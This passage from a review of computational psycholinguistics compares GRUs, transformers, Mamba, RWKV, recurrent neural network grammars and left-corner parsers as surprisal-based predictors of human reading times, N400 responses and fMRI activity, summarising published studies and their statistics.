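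The gated networks eventually predicted text better, and so they fit the human data better. At equal accuracy, the three network types fit all three measures about equally well. The only sign of a qualitative difference was that surprisal from the simple network explained some variation in the N400 that the gated networks missed. Aurnhammer and Frank suggest that the N400 may be fairly insensitive to distant words. Gates may still improve a model of reading, but apparently only by making it a better language model.

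### Recurrence or attention

Merkx and Frank used the same human data to compare GRUs with transformers. Their GRU carried 500 numbers from word to word, and their transformer ran eight attention operations in parallel in each layer. They built their own models partly because most ready-made models split words into fragments, while the participants had read whole words. Both used the same 10,134-word vocabulary.

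The matching described earlier worked fairly well. At the end of training, the best type of network (a two-layer transformer) had an average log-probability only 0.17 higher than the worst (a two-layer GRU). Comparing the types at equal accuracy controlled for the remaining difference.

| Measure | How people read | Data points | Better fit at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading time | word by word, 361 sentences | 136,727 | transformer |
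| Gaze duration | whole sentences, the 205 shortest | 33,001 | neither |
| N400 | word by word, the 205 shortest | 32,417 | transformer |

The GRU predicted the N400 better than the transformer earlier in training, between 3,000 and 300,000 sentences. The final comparison was between the best version of each type, a one-layer GRU and a two-layer transformer, which were less closely matched in size than the one-layer versions. Based on the dimensions in the paper, a second layer adds roughly 1.5 million weights to a transformer of 9.6 million. But a second layer did not help the GRU, and even made its predictions of reading times worse, so size alone probably does not explain the result.

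Merkx and Frank had expected the opposite, since the transformer's memory seemed implausible as a model of people. One explanation they considered is that the transformer's memory helps on longer sentences. When they split the self-paced data by sentence length, the transformer had an advantage only on the longer sentences, with no notable difference on the 205 shortest. Their other explanation is that reading word by word, with no chance to look back, makes people rely more on memory retrieval, which attention resembles. The first explanation doesn't account for the transformer's advantage on the N400 data, which contain only short sentences, and the second doesn't account for its lack of advantage when participants read the same sentences word by word at their own pace.

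They took their results as evidence for cue-based retrieval, which seems too strong. The models received one sentence at a time, and the longest had 39 words, so the experiment provides little evidence about memory over paragraphs. Surprisal also depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to words. A better fit therefore shows that the transformer's probabilities are closer to readers' expectations, but not that readers form those expectations in the same way.

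Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021), in *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*, examined where the transformer's advantage in predicting the N400 lies. They used EEG recordings from 44 people reading sentences such as "It's hard to admit when one is…" with one of four endings: "wrong" (the most expected), "incorrect" (unexpected but related to "wrong"), "lonely" (unexpected and unrelated) or "screened" (implausible). The N400 grew in that order. Surprisal from GPT-2 also rose at each step, while surprisal from a very large LSTM did not separate "incorrect" from "lonely".

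The researchers then used each model's own word representations to measure how similar each final word was in meaning to the words before it. Similarity was more closely tied to surprisal in GPT-2 (a correlation of −0.48) than in the LSTM (−0.20). Adding similarity to the regression improved the LSTM's fit but not GPT-2's. They suggest that GPT-2 can draw on each earlier word directly, so related words make the final word more likely, much as they do for people. This is plausible, but GPT-2 had also trained on about ten times as much text, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of direct access from that of the extra training.

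### What Mamba and RWKV change

LSTMs and GRUs are slow to train on large collections of text because each state depends on the one before, so the computer must process a text in order. By 2023, two newer recurrent designs had removed most of this obstacle, making it possible to compare recurrent networks and transformers with billions of parameters.

RWKV starts from attention and changes the weights. In a transformer, the weight of an earlier word depends on how well its key matches the query of the current word. In RWKV, as Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, define it, there is no query. Each earlier word has a key of its own, and its weight shrinks with distance. Leaving out a special term for the current word, the weight of word *i* at word *t* is proportional to

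$$e^{\,k_i - (t-1-i)\,w}$$

where *w* is a decay rate, zero or greater, that the network learns separately for each entry in its lists. With an invented rate of 0.1, a word loses about a tenth of its weight with every further word and has 37 percent left after ten. Since every old weight shrinks by the same factor at each step, the network can keep one running total and never needs to store the words. The price is that the current word cannot call up a particular earlier word. It can only turn up or down how much of the faded mixture it lets through.

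Mamba has a state that it updates much like an LSTM's memory, except that the old state enters only by multiplication and addition, which is what allows fast training. In simplified form, for one entry of the state,

$$h_t = a^{\Delta_t}\, h_{t-1} + b_t\, x_t$$

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is fixed after training. The step size Δ depends on the current input, and so does *b*, which grows with Δ. If *a* is 0.9, a step of 0.1 keeps 99 percent of the old value and a step of 5 keeps 59 percent. A larger step therefore clears more of the memory and takes in more of the new word, so a word with a very small step is mostly ignored.

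Neither RWKV nor Mamba has to forget the way a person does. RWKV can learn a decay rate of zero. Gu and Dao designed Mamba to retain relevant information indefinitely, and on artificial copying tasks it did so over more than a million tokens. Both models have a bounded state, but it is an open question how much this limits what they retain from a thousand-word story.

### Mamba and RWKV as models of readers

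Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Revenge of the Fallen?*, compared five Mamba models, four RWKV models and five Pythia transformers. The models had about 130 million to 3 billion parameters and were all trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. The comparison used twelve human datasets, six of N400 responses and six of reading times.

| Human data | Best fit at equal size | Effect of a larger model |
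|---|---|---|
| N400, six experiments | Mamba, at most sizes | better in four of the six |
| Brothers and Kuperberg's controlled sentences, self-paced | Mamba and RWKV, at all but one size | better |
| Dundee and Provo, go-past time | Pythia, at every size (one tie) | worse |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading and Maze | Pythia, at most sizes | worse |
| Brown, self-paced | no clear winner | probably worse |

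The newer recurrent networks predicted the N400 better than transformers, reversing the earlier result, but with only 14 models per dataset, none of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The clearest statistical result favors transformers, as Mamba fit both eye-tracking corpora significantly worse than Pythia.

Part of the difference in fit to reading times follows from how well each model predicts text. At equal size, Mamba usually has the lowest perplexity and RWKV the highest. All these models were trained on far more than two billion tokens, the point after which fit to reading times tends to fall, so on ordinary text a better predictor should fit reading times less well. When Michaelov and colleagues compared models at equal perplexity instead of equal size, Mamba's deficit shrank by more than half but stayed significant on Dundee, and was no longer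 significant on Provo. RWKV's deficits grew. Overall, the gaps between architectures were small compared with those between small and large models of the same architecture.

These results make it hard to infer how human memory works from which model fits best. If the transformer's better fit to the N400 in 2020 was evidence for retrieval, Mamba's better fit to the same measure in 2024 should count as evidence for compression. More specific behaviour, such as agreement errors, doesn't settle the question either. Transformers make human-like agreement errors, which researchers have taken as a sign of cue-based retrieval, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that older recurrent networks make them too, possibly because their compressed state blurs the nouns together. A more human-like memory can also go with a worse fit. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs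 reading time prediction* (2025), transformers with a built-in fading memory predicted reading times less accurately.

In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) used Mamba's step size instead of surprisal. They treated it as a kind of processing time and tested whether people spend longer on words where the step is large. They averaged the step size within each layer and used it to predict reading times in Natural Stories and in OneStop, an eye-tracking corpus of articles with 180 readers. In Natural Stories, the average step size from the best layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba explained 22 percent of the variance on its own, against 21 percent for GPT-2's surprisal.

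Most of that overlaps with simpler properties of the words. In the smallest Mamba, the best layer explained 18 percent of the variance alone, but adding it to a regression with word length, frequency, position and GPT-2's surprisal raised the explained variance only from about 53 to 54 percent. The gain was still significant, as it was for 8 of the 24 layers. With those controls, however, the coefficient for the current word was negative. A larger step went with faster reading of that word and slower reading of the next two words, which fits a delayed effect better than a literal processing time.

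In most of Mamba's layers, the step size jumps at the start of a sentence, as if the model cleared its memory there, but this does not happen in the two layers that best predicted reading times on Natural Stories. Those two layers seem to carry information across sentences, and switching either of them off badly damaged Mamba's ability to repeat a six-digit number from hundreds of tokens earlier. They were not especially good predictors on OneStop, however, and Yamamoto and colleagues do not claim to know why the step size predicts reading times.

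### The cost of a distant subject

Many things besides memory influence reading times on ordinary text. Nusbaumer and colleagues' controlled sentences, which vary only the words between "The violinist" and "leaves", come closer to testing the effect of memory directly.

The dataset has 60 sets of six such sentences, plus 90 control sentences in which only prepositional phrases separate the subject from the verb. The researchers replaced verbs that were easy to predict from the subject, so a violinist "leaves" rather than "plays". They measured surprisal with five-word n-gram models and with three sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and Mamba.

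Across all words, the correlation between surprisal and reading time was between 0.51 and 0.53 for every model, including the n-gram models. At the main verb, when four words separated it from its subject, the correlation fell to between 0.31 and 0.39 for the neural models and to about 0.15 for the n-gram models, which is not reliably different from zero. The neural models still ranked the four-word cases in the right order, with the highest surprisal after "that the conductor followed".

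With nine words in between, the smallest Mamba had the highest correlation, 0.41, against 0.35 for the best transformers. Nusbaumer and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of limited memory. The evidence is weak because the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely (0.24 to 0.57 for Mamba, 0.18 to 0.52 for the larger of the two best transformers) and the two bigger Mambas, at 0.27 and 0.29, were no better than the transformers. If Mamba's state reproduced the effect of distance on human reading, its surprisals should leave less of that effect for the regression to explain by counting the words in between than the transformers' surprisals do. But adding this count improved the fit at the verb about as much for Mamba as for Pythia, and less for GPT-2.

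All the models fail to predict the size of the effect. The researchers used Natural Stories to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, counting the three preceding words as well, and from this predicted the slowdown at the verb. The table compares these predictions with readers' actual slowdown, in milliseconds relative to the sentence with nothing in between.

| Between subject and verb | Readers | N-gram model | Mamba, 130M | Pythia, 70M | Pythia, 1.4B |
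|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the large orchestra" | 22 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| "that followed the conductor" | 49 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| "that the conductor followed" | 93 | 2.0 | 0.1 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| two clauses of the "that followed" type | 14 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| two clauses of the "that the conductor followed" type | 63 | 1.7 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.4 |

Mamba's predictions are nearly the same as those of the larger Pythia, a transformer with full access to the subject. The n-gram model, which has no access to the subject in any of these sentences, came slightly closer to the 93 milliseconds than either, but still predicted no more than 2 of them. These conversions are rough. Only four of the nine models the researchers could test gave a reliable rate, and the table shows those four.

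Even at Smith and Levy's higher rate of 3.75 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 93 milliseconds needs about 25 extra bits, so "leaves" would have to become some 33 million times less likely. Forgetting alone cannot do that, because a model that had lost the whole sentence would still give "leaves" a probability close to its frequency in English, and a word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a surprisal of about 17 bits. To reach 25 extra bits, the model would have to predict something else with great confidence, as if it had misread the sentence. A tighter limit on the state might bring a recurrent network's predictions closer to a reader's, but most of the 93 milliseconds would probably have to come from something that surprisal does not measure, such as the time needed to retrieve "violinist".

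## Left-corner parsers and reading times

Recurrent networks and standard transformers learn from strings of words, with no information about phrases. If readers build phrases as they read, a model that also builds them may give words more human-like probabilities. Researchers disagreed about this before they tested neural parsers. In 2011, Frank and Bod compared grammars, which assign probabilities to a sentence's possible phrase structures, with models that use only word order, including simple recurrent networks. They replaced every word with its part of speech, so the models predicted "noun" or "preposition" instead of particular words. The grammars predicted the text of the Dundee corpus better, but the recurrent networks predicted its reading times better. Frank and Bod concluded that readers are insensitive to hierarchical structure.

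Fossum and Levy (2012), in *Sequential vs. Hierarchical Syntactic Models of Human Incremental Sentence Processing*, traced the result to the baseline. It controlled for how likely each word is after the one before it, but the estimates seemed to come from the Dundee corpus alone, which is far too small. When they added estimates from three larger collections of text, the differences between the grammars and the networks disappeared. They then let the grammars predict actual words, which gave the grammars an advantage because the networks still predicted only parts of speech. Every word-based grammar now explained reading times beyond the best network, and the network explained a smaller amount beyond every grammar. Adding the strongest grammar to the network reduced deviance by 23.45, while adding the network to that grammar reduced it by 4.50. It remained unclear whether phrase structure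 helps when both kinds of model predict words and learn from the same text.

### Recurrent neural network grammars

Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, introduced a neural network that made a more even contest possible. An RNNG generates a sentence together with its phrase structure, using three kinds of action:

- open a phrase with a certain label, such as noun phrase
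- generate a word
- close the phrase it opened most recently

The RNNG keeps its work on a stack, a list that it changes only at the end. The original version works top-down, opening a phrase before generating any of the words inside it. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro et al., 2018) added bottom-up and left-corner versions. The bottom-up version builds a phrase only when all its parts are complete. The left-corner version generates the first part, then opens the phrase, then generates the rest. The table shows how each version produces "The fox eats worms", where S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase.

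| Step | Top-down | Bottom-up | Left-corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open S | "The" | "The" |
| 2 | open NP | "fox" | open NP |
| 3 | "The" | build NP | "fox" |
| 4 | "fox" | "eats" | close NP |
| 5 | close NP | "worms" | open S |
| 6 | open VP | build NP | "eats" |
| 7 | "eats" | build VP | open VP |
| 8 | open NP | build S | "worms" |
| 9 | "worms" | stop | open NP |
| 10 | close NP | | close NP |
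| 11 | close VP | | close VP |
| 12 | close S | | close S |

After step 4, the top-down stack holds four items: the open S, the open NP, "The" and "fox". To close the noun phrase, the network removes its label and two words, combines them into one list of numbers with a pair of LSTMs that read the phrase forwards and backwards, and puts the result back as a single item. When it generates "eats", the stack therefore holds only the open S, the finished "The fox" and the open VP. A longer subject would still take up one item. In Kuncoro and colleagues' example, "The flowers in the vase are blooming", an RNNG has three items on its stack when it reaches the verb, while an LSTM that reads the same words and phrase labels as a plain sequence has fifteen. "The violinist that the conductor followed" would also be one item, right next to "leaves".

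At every step the network uses softmax to assign a probability to each action that is possible at that point. The probability of a sentence with a particular tree is the product of the probabilities of all the actions that produce it:

$$P(\text{words}, \text{tree}) = \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Surprisal requires the probability of the words alone, which is the sum over all their possible trees. Hale's parser could add up every structure efficiently because its grammar gave each rule a fixed probability. In an RNNG, the probability of an action depends on everything the network has done so far, so an exact sum is out of reach. Researchers approximate it with beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial parses at each word and drops the rest. Parses need different numbers of actions to reach the same word, so the search ranks them against each other once they have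 generated it. If *B* is the set of parses in the beam after word *t*, then

$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) \approx \log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \in B_{t-1}} P(w_1 \dots w_{t-1}, y)}{\sum_{y \in B_t} P(w_1 \dots w_t, y)}$$

In an invented example, the beam holds two parses with probabilities 0.006 and 0.002, which become 0.0003 and 0.0007 after the next word. The total falls from 0.008 to 0.001, a factor of 8, so the surprisal is 3 bits. A beam with room for only one parse would have kept the first, whose probability falls by a factor of 20, and the surprisal would be 4.3 bits. Beam width therefore affects a model's predictions even when its parameters stay the same, and a very narrow beam can lose the correct parse of a garden-path sentence.

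### How much each strategy has to remember

The case for left-corner parsing is older than neural parsers and rests on memory. In 1991, Abney and Johnson, in *Memory Requirements and Local Ambiguities of Parsing Strategies*, counted the unfinished items that each strategy has to hold. An item is a word or phrase, and it counts as unfinished until the parser has built both the phrase it belongs to and all of its own parts. The counts depend on the shape of the sentence. Resnik, in *Left-Corner Parsing and Psychological Plausibility* (1992), illustrates the three shapes:

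- left-branching, where phrases begin with other phrases: "John's brother's cat despises rats"
- right-branching, where phrases end with other phrases: "This is the dog that chased the cat that bit the rat"
- centre-embedded, where clauses interrupt one another: "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit ate the cheese"

People read the first two shapes easily and struggle with the third. To explain this difficulty by memory, a parser should hold few items for the first two and many for the third. Below are the largest numbers of unfinished items held at once for a ten-word sentence, calculated with Abney and Johnson's formulas for trees in which every phrase has two parts. The entries without numbers come from Resnik.

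| Strategy | Left-branching | Right-branching | Centre-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Bottom-up | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Left-corner, early attachment | 2 | 3 | grows with depth |
| Left-corner, late attachment | constant | grows with length | grows with depth |

A top-down parser has to open every level of "John's brother's cat" before it reaches "John". A bottom-up parser cannot finish any clause of the sentence about the dog until it reaches the last word. Each strategy therefore predicts that one of the easy shapes is harder than centre-embedding. Only the left-corner parser with early attachment matches what people find difficult.

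Early and late attachment differ in when the parser connects a new phrase to the phrase above it. In "The fox eats worms", a left-corner parser proposes the verb phrase at "eats". An arc-eager parser attaches it to the sentence immediately. The sentence then has both its parts, so the parser no longer needs to hold it. An arc-standard parser waits until the verb phrase is complete, so in a right-branching sentence every clause stays unfinished until the end. Resnik found that an arc-standard left-corner parser behaves almost exactly like a bottom-up one, and argued that early attachment matters more than the left-corner order.

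The left-corner RNNG is arc-standard. In the table for "The fox eats worms", its last three phrases all close at the end, as in the top-down version. On English Wikipedia sentences, Kuncoro and colleagues measured an average stack depth of 11.45 items for the left-corner RNNG, compared with 12.29 for the top-down one and 7.41 for the bottom-up one. The left-corner RNNG therefore lacks most of the memory advantage that made the strategy attractive to psycholinguists.

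Surprisal does not include memory demands, because the model has no penalty for a deep stack. If surprisal is the only link to reading times, a parsing strategy can affect the predictions in two ways. It changes what the network learns, because the network makes its decisions in a different order and with different information. It also changes which parses stay in the beam.

Kuncoro and colleagues tested the first of these effects on subject-verb agreement in English. They trained the models on about 142,000 sentences and measured how often each preferred the wrong verb form when nouns of the opposite grammatical number stood between the verb and its subject. With four such nouns, the average error rate was 8.9 percent for the top-down RNNG, 9.7 percent for the bottom-up one and 9.9 percent for the left-corner one, against 14.1 percent for the best LSTM. LSTMs that learned the phrase labels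 as part of the sequence, but did not combine finished phrases into single items, did no better than ordinary LSTMs on these hard cases, so combining phrases seems to help more than having the labels. People also make agreement errors, so a model that makes fewer is not necessarily closer to a human reader.

### Japanese eye tracking

Japanese is a better test of left-corner parsing than English because its verbs come last and its modifiers come before the nouns they describe, which produces many left-branching structures. In *Modeling Human Sentence Processing with Left-Corner Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, Yoshida, Noji and Oseki (2021) compared how well a top-down RNNG, a left-corner RNNG and an LSTM predict Japanese reading times. Each model had two layers of 256 units. The researchers trained each one three times, with different random seeds, on 67,018 sentences that linguists had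 annotated for phrase structure, although the LSTM saw only the words.

The human data were first-pass reading times for the phrases of 218 sentences. Excluding skipped phrases, phrases with word fragments unknown to the models, and outliers left 12,087 observations. The baseline included the length and frequency of the current and previous phrase and its position on the line and screen. The table shows how much adding each model's surprisal reduced the deviance, compared with either the baseline alone or a regression that already contained another model's surprisal.

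| Added surprisal | Baseline alone | With LSTM | With top-down RNNG | With left-corner RNNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 260.26 | – | 2.94 | 0.71 |
| Top-down RNNG | 299.50 | 42.18 | – | 4.56 |
| Left-corner RNNG | 306.78 | 47.23 | 11.84 | – |

Yoshida and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0056 because they ran nine tests. The three smallest numbers missed this threshold and the others met it. Both RNNGs predicted reading times beyond what the LSTM could, and the LSTM added nothing reliable to either RNNG. The left-corner RNNG also improved on the top-down one, but its gain over the baseline was only 2 percent larger than the top-down RNNG's, compared with 18 percent larger than the LSTM's.

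Some RNNGs fit reading times better than the LSTM despite having higher perplexity, so better text prediction does not explain their advantage. The left-corner RNNG, however, predicted the text better and parsed more accurately than the top-down one, so its better fit may come from its accuracy and not from a more human-like order of parsing decisions. Among the RNNGs, lower perplexity went with better fit. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues had found the reverse the same year among the better Japanese models without phrase structure. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that phrase structure restores the usual relationship in Japanese, but they compared a much narrower range of models, since their RNNGs differed only in strategy, beam width and random seed.

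They ran each RNNG with six beam widths, keeping 100 to 1,000 partial parses while it worked towards the next word and a tenth as many once it had generated the word. The top-down RNNG needed a wide beam to do well on fit to reading times, perplexity or parsing accuracy. The left-corner RNNG did well even with a narrow beam.

The reason is again the left-branching structure. Before the first word of "John's brother's cat", a top-down parser has to open one noun phrase for the whole, another for "John's brother" and a third for "John". Nothing in the sentence so far indicates that it needs three, so it has to keep a separate parse for each possible depth, and these take up space in the beam. A left-corner parser opens each noun phrase only after processing its first part, so it doesn't have to guess the depth.

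Yoshida and colleagues take the good results with narrow beams as a sign that left-corner parsing is closer to what people do, since readers probably consider only a few analyses at once. Even their narrowest beam held ten parses per word, which seems a lot. To address this, they applied a 1996 proposal by Jurafsky that readers drop any analysis more than 3.8 to 5.6 times less probable than the best one. Under this rule, an average of 3 to 4 parses in their widest beam would remain for the top-down RNNG and 4 to 6 for the left-corner one. However, this count makes the models seem closer to human readers than they are, because they computed surprisal from all 100 parses, and a parse that failed Jurafsky's test at one word could still become the best a few words later.

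The range of beam widths tested also weakens the comparison between the strategies. For each RNNG, the statistical tests used the width that gave the best fit, which was 400 for the left-corner model and 1,000 for the top-down one. Since 1,000 was the largest width in the study, a wider beam might have improved the top-down model's fit and closed some of the small gap.

Yoshida and colleagues also had to approximate left-corner parsing. They used the arc-standard version because an existing neural parser with early attachment needed an extremely wide beam to reach reasonable accuracy. The approximation probably matters less in Japanese than in English, because both versions need little memory for left-branching structures.

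The choice of comparison models matters more, because the study included no transformer or n-gram model. Yoshida and colleagues left both for future work. Beating an LSTM does not show that a parser would beat a standard transformer, since transformers generally did better than LSTMs in the English comparison by Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues. Wilcox and colleagues also found that RNNGs did worse than LSTMs on English, which Yoshida and colleagues attribute to the difference between the languages. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different training text and reading data, and neither tested both languages.

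### A left-corner parser against GPT-2

The main English result for left-corner parsing comes from a model with much more linguistic knowledge than an RNNG. The model, from *Comparison of Structural Parsers and Neural Language Models as Surprisal Estimators* (Oh, Clark and Schuler, 2022), is a left-corner parser that attaches phrases early. It stores an unfinished sentence as a few fragments, each of which is a phrase that still lacks one part. For example, *S/NP* is a sentence (S) that still lacks a noun phrase (NP). The memory holds only a small, fixed number of fragments, and earlier work had found that four are enough for large collections of English text.

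*Language Processing as Hierarchic Sequential Prediction* (2013), which describes an earlier parser of the same kind, uses the example "the studio bought the publisher's rights". After "the studio bought", the parser holds one fragment, a sentence that lacks a noun phrase. It then reads "the" and has to decide where the word belongs. If "the" begins the object itself, as in "bought the rights", the parser attaches it to the existing fragment, which becomes a sentence that lacks a noun. If "the" begins something inside the object, as it does here, the parser starts a second fragment, a noun phrase that lacks a noun. It now holds two fragments, and "publisher" completes the second. Every word requires two such yes-or-no decisions:

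1. whether the word completes the most recent fragment or starts something new
2. whether the result joins the fragment before it or becomes a fragment of its own

Oh and colleagues' parser makes these decisions with neural networks that receive more information than the usual phrase labels. The labels come from a detailed grammar that records which parts a phrase still needs. The networks also track who does what, so in "Many people eat pasta" the parser marks pasta as the thing eaten. To generate a word, the parser spells out its base form letter by letter and then applies one of about 600 rules, such as the one that turns "say" into "said". It can therefore assign a probability to words it has never seen. It calculates surprisal with a beam of 5,000.

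Oh and colleagues compared this parser with three others and with four language models that had no built-in syntax.

| Model | Training text |
|---|---|
| Their left-corner parser | *Wall Street Journal* articles with annotated trees, roughly 1 million words |
| Two other left-corner parsers and a top-down RNNG | the same articles |
| Smaller LSTM | Wikipedia, 80 million tokens |
| Larger LSTM | news text, 800 million tokens |
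| Five-word n-gram model | newswire, 3 billion tokens |
| GPT-2 XL | web pages, 8 billion tokens |

They tested surprisal from each model on half of the self-paced reading times in Natural Stories (385,197 observations) and half of the go-past times in Dundee (97,392). They also used functional MRI data, which track blood oxygen in the brain, from 78 people who had listened to the Natural Stories texts. Their left-corner parser fit both sets of reading data best, and significantly better than GPT-2 XL, although GPT-2 XL and the other language models had lower perplexity. In contrast, GPT-2 XL fit the brain data best, and the left-corner parser did worse than both LSTMs.

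The reading results depend partly on the type of regression. Oh and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that estimates how long each word's effect lasts, which matters especially for self-paced reading. With this method, the n-gram model fit the self-paced reading times best, even though it uses at most the four preceding words. The left-corner parser still fit them better than the LSTMs and GPT-2 XL. Results on Dundee barely changed. When Oh and colleagues also added word frequency to the baseline, the difference between the parser and GPT-2 XL remained significant on Natural Stories but apparently not on Dundee.

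It is also unclear how much of the parser's success comes from phrase structure. Oh and colleagues tested two reduced versions. Removing the component that spells words and applies word-formation rules made the fit to self-paced reading times considerably worse. Removing the phrase labels left the fit close to the full parser's in the first analysis, and it fell below all the other parsers only when the researchers changed the regression method. This version still had its fragments and its record of who does what, so the result does not show that structure is useless. But the two comparisons suggest that a good part of the advantage comes from knowledge about word forms, which has little to do with left-corner parsing.

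### The problem of unequal training

GPT-2 XL was trained on about 8,000 times as much text as the left-corner parser. Oh and colleagues argue that this makes the parser's success more impressive, because its linguistic knowledge lets it get closer to human readers with far less data. But most transformers start to predict reading times less well after about two billion tokens of training, and GPT-2 XL was trained on four times that many, so the extra training may have made it easier to beat.

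Too much training cannot fully explain the parser's advantage, because the two LSTMs were trained on well under two billion tokens and still fit reading times less well. However, LSTMs were among the weaker models in Wilcox and colleagues' comparison, so a transformer with a similar amount of training might have done better.

GPT-2 XL was also the wrong size for a fair test, since GPT-2 small fit reading times best in the same paper. Oh and colleagues report significance tests of the left-corner parser against GPT-2 XL but not against GPT-2 small. The experiment shows that a parser with a small training set can beat a very large transformer on reading times, but not that it beats the best standard transformer.

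Training every model on the same sentences would not settle the question either. The parsers also learn from trees drawn by linguists, which give them information that a transformer would have to work out from the words. Such trees are scarce, and a transformer trained on only a million words predicts text poorly. The parsers are less accurate on text from sources they were not trained on. The left-corner parser scored 82.64 out of 100 for parsing accuracy on unseen *Wall Street Journal* text, but 71.86 on Natural Stories and 69.87 on Dundee. Despite these errors, it predicted reading times better than any other model in the first analysis. A more informative test would train both kinds of model on the same large body of text, with trees from an automatic parser, and compare them at equal perplexity. Yoshida and colleagues came closest to equal training, but their comparison model was an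 LSTM.

### Common word orders

Left-corner models have also been used to study why some combinations of word order are common around the world and others rare. For example, languages that put the verb last usually place words like "on" after the noun. In *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2024) used 64 artificial languages that shared one grammar and differed only in word order. They trained 23 types of model on 16,000 sentences from each language and checked whether the models had lower perplexity on the orders that are more common among 1,616 real languages. Models with left-corner parsing generally matched the real distribution better than top-down models or models without phrase structure. RNNGs did poorly on average, but improved when simple recurrent networks with weaker memory replaced their LSTMs. No model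 reproduced the preferences for the order of subject, verb and object found in real languages. The study did not measure human reading, so its results bear on human processing only if languages have evolved to be easy to process.

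## Parsing models and brain recordings

A parser opens and closes phrases and keeps track of alternative analyses, but its word probabilities do not show this work. If people do something similar, the effort might appear in their brain activity even where it does not slow their reading. Researchers can therefore use brain recordings to test whether a parser's surprisal fits the signal better than a word-sequence model's, and whether the amount of parsing work explains any more of the signal.

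### From words to brain signals

EEG picks up voltages that tens of thousands of neurons produce together. It follows brain activity millisecond by millisecond but gives only a rough idea of where the activity arises. Functional MRI (fMRI) locates activity fairly precisely, but the oxygenated blood it tracks arrives 4 to 8 seconds late, according to Hale, Campanelli and colleagues (2021) in *Neuro-computational models of language processing*.

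For EEG, researchers cut the recording into one segment per word and run a separate regression at each electrode and time point after the word begins. The regressions show when, and roughly where on the scalp, the voltage depends on surprisal.

For fMRI, researchers first convert the word-by-word values into a predicted blood signal. They scale a standard response curve by each word's surprisal and add the curves together. In an invented example, one bit of surprisal raises the signal by 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 0.5 units after 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. If a 4-bit word comes at the start and a 10-bit word two seconds later, the predicted signal at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds is 0.8, 5.2, 12, 12 and 5. The regression tests how closely a curve like this follows the measured signal. The responses to the two words merge into one hump, and ordinary speech has several words per second, so fMRI provides little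 information about any single word.

### Listening to *Alice*

Hale, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Syntax in Human Encephalography with Beam Search*, recorded EEG from 33 people as they listened to the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They trained a top-down RNNG on the other eleven chapters, about 25,000 words, with trees from an automatic parser. From its beam they took four measures at every word:

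- surprisal
- the number of steps the search needed before enough parses had reached the next word, here called the action count
- entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about which parse is right
- the change in entropy since the previous word

The study compared the RNNG with an LSTM trained on the same chapters and with a version of the RNNG that does not combine finished phrases into single items.

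Surprisal from the LSTM did not reliably predict the voltage at any electrode or moment. Surprisal and action count from the RNNG each did, but in different parts of the signal. The table shows the three regions that the researchers then examined more closely. The P600 is a positive voltage at the back of the head that researchers link to violated syntactic expectations.

| Part of the signal | Time after the word begins | RNNG measure that explained it | Did combining phrases help? |
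|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the head | 200–400 ms | surprisal | yes |
| N400 | 300–500 ms | none | – |
| P600 | 600–700 ms | action count | not reliably |

Hale and colleagues tested each of the four RNNG measures at six beam widths. Eight of the 24 pairings were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. The test of phrase combination is less reliable because it used only those eight pairings. They had been selected because the full RNNG gave significant results on the same recordings, which biased the comparison against the stripped-down version.

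The LSTM's failure is also hard to interpret. It did not even predict the N400, which recurrent networks predicted well in the comparisons with transformers. Hale and colleagues suggest that their choice of electrodes, or using speech instead of written text, might be responsible. The small amount of training text seems at least as likely a cause. The LSTM was trained on most of one children's book, far less text than Merkx and Frank's networks were trained on, so it does not represent word-sequence models well.

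### Where the parser fits in the brain

Brennan, Dyer and colleagues (2020), in *Localizing syntactic predictions using recurrent neural network grammars*, used public fMRI recordings of people listening to an audiobook. This time the LSTM was strong, and its surprisal correlated with activity across many temporal and frontal regions. Surprisal from the RNNG also captured activity towards the back of the left temporal lobe. The action count correlated with activity in the left temporal lobe and in the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, a region long associated with grammar.

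According to Hale and colleagues' 2021 review, the action count improved the fit to fMRI data only when the parser combined words into phrases. This effect was statistically independent of predictability, so surprisal alone could not explain it. In EEG, by contrast, combining phrases mattered for surprisal but not reliably for the action count. The two methods pick up different aspects of brain activity, so both findings could be right, but neither confirms the other.

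### Japanese readers in the scanner

Both studies used English and a top-down parser. In *Localizing Syntactic Composition with Left-Corner Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, Sugimoto, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) asked whether a left-corner parser does better in Japanese. They had the same reasons for using Japanese as the eye-tracking work. They scanned 42 people reading 20 newspaper articles, shown one phrase per second, and analysed the data from 34.

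The models were those Yoshida and colleagues had trained for their eye-tracking study, plus a five-gram model trained on the same sentences. On the newspaper articles, the LSTM and the left-corner RNNG had almost the same perplexity (166.5 and 166.9), so better text prediction cannot explain a difference between those two. The top-down RNNG was somewhat worse, at 177.8.

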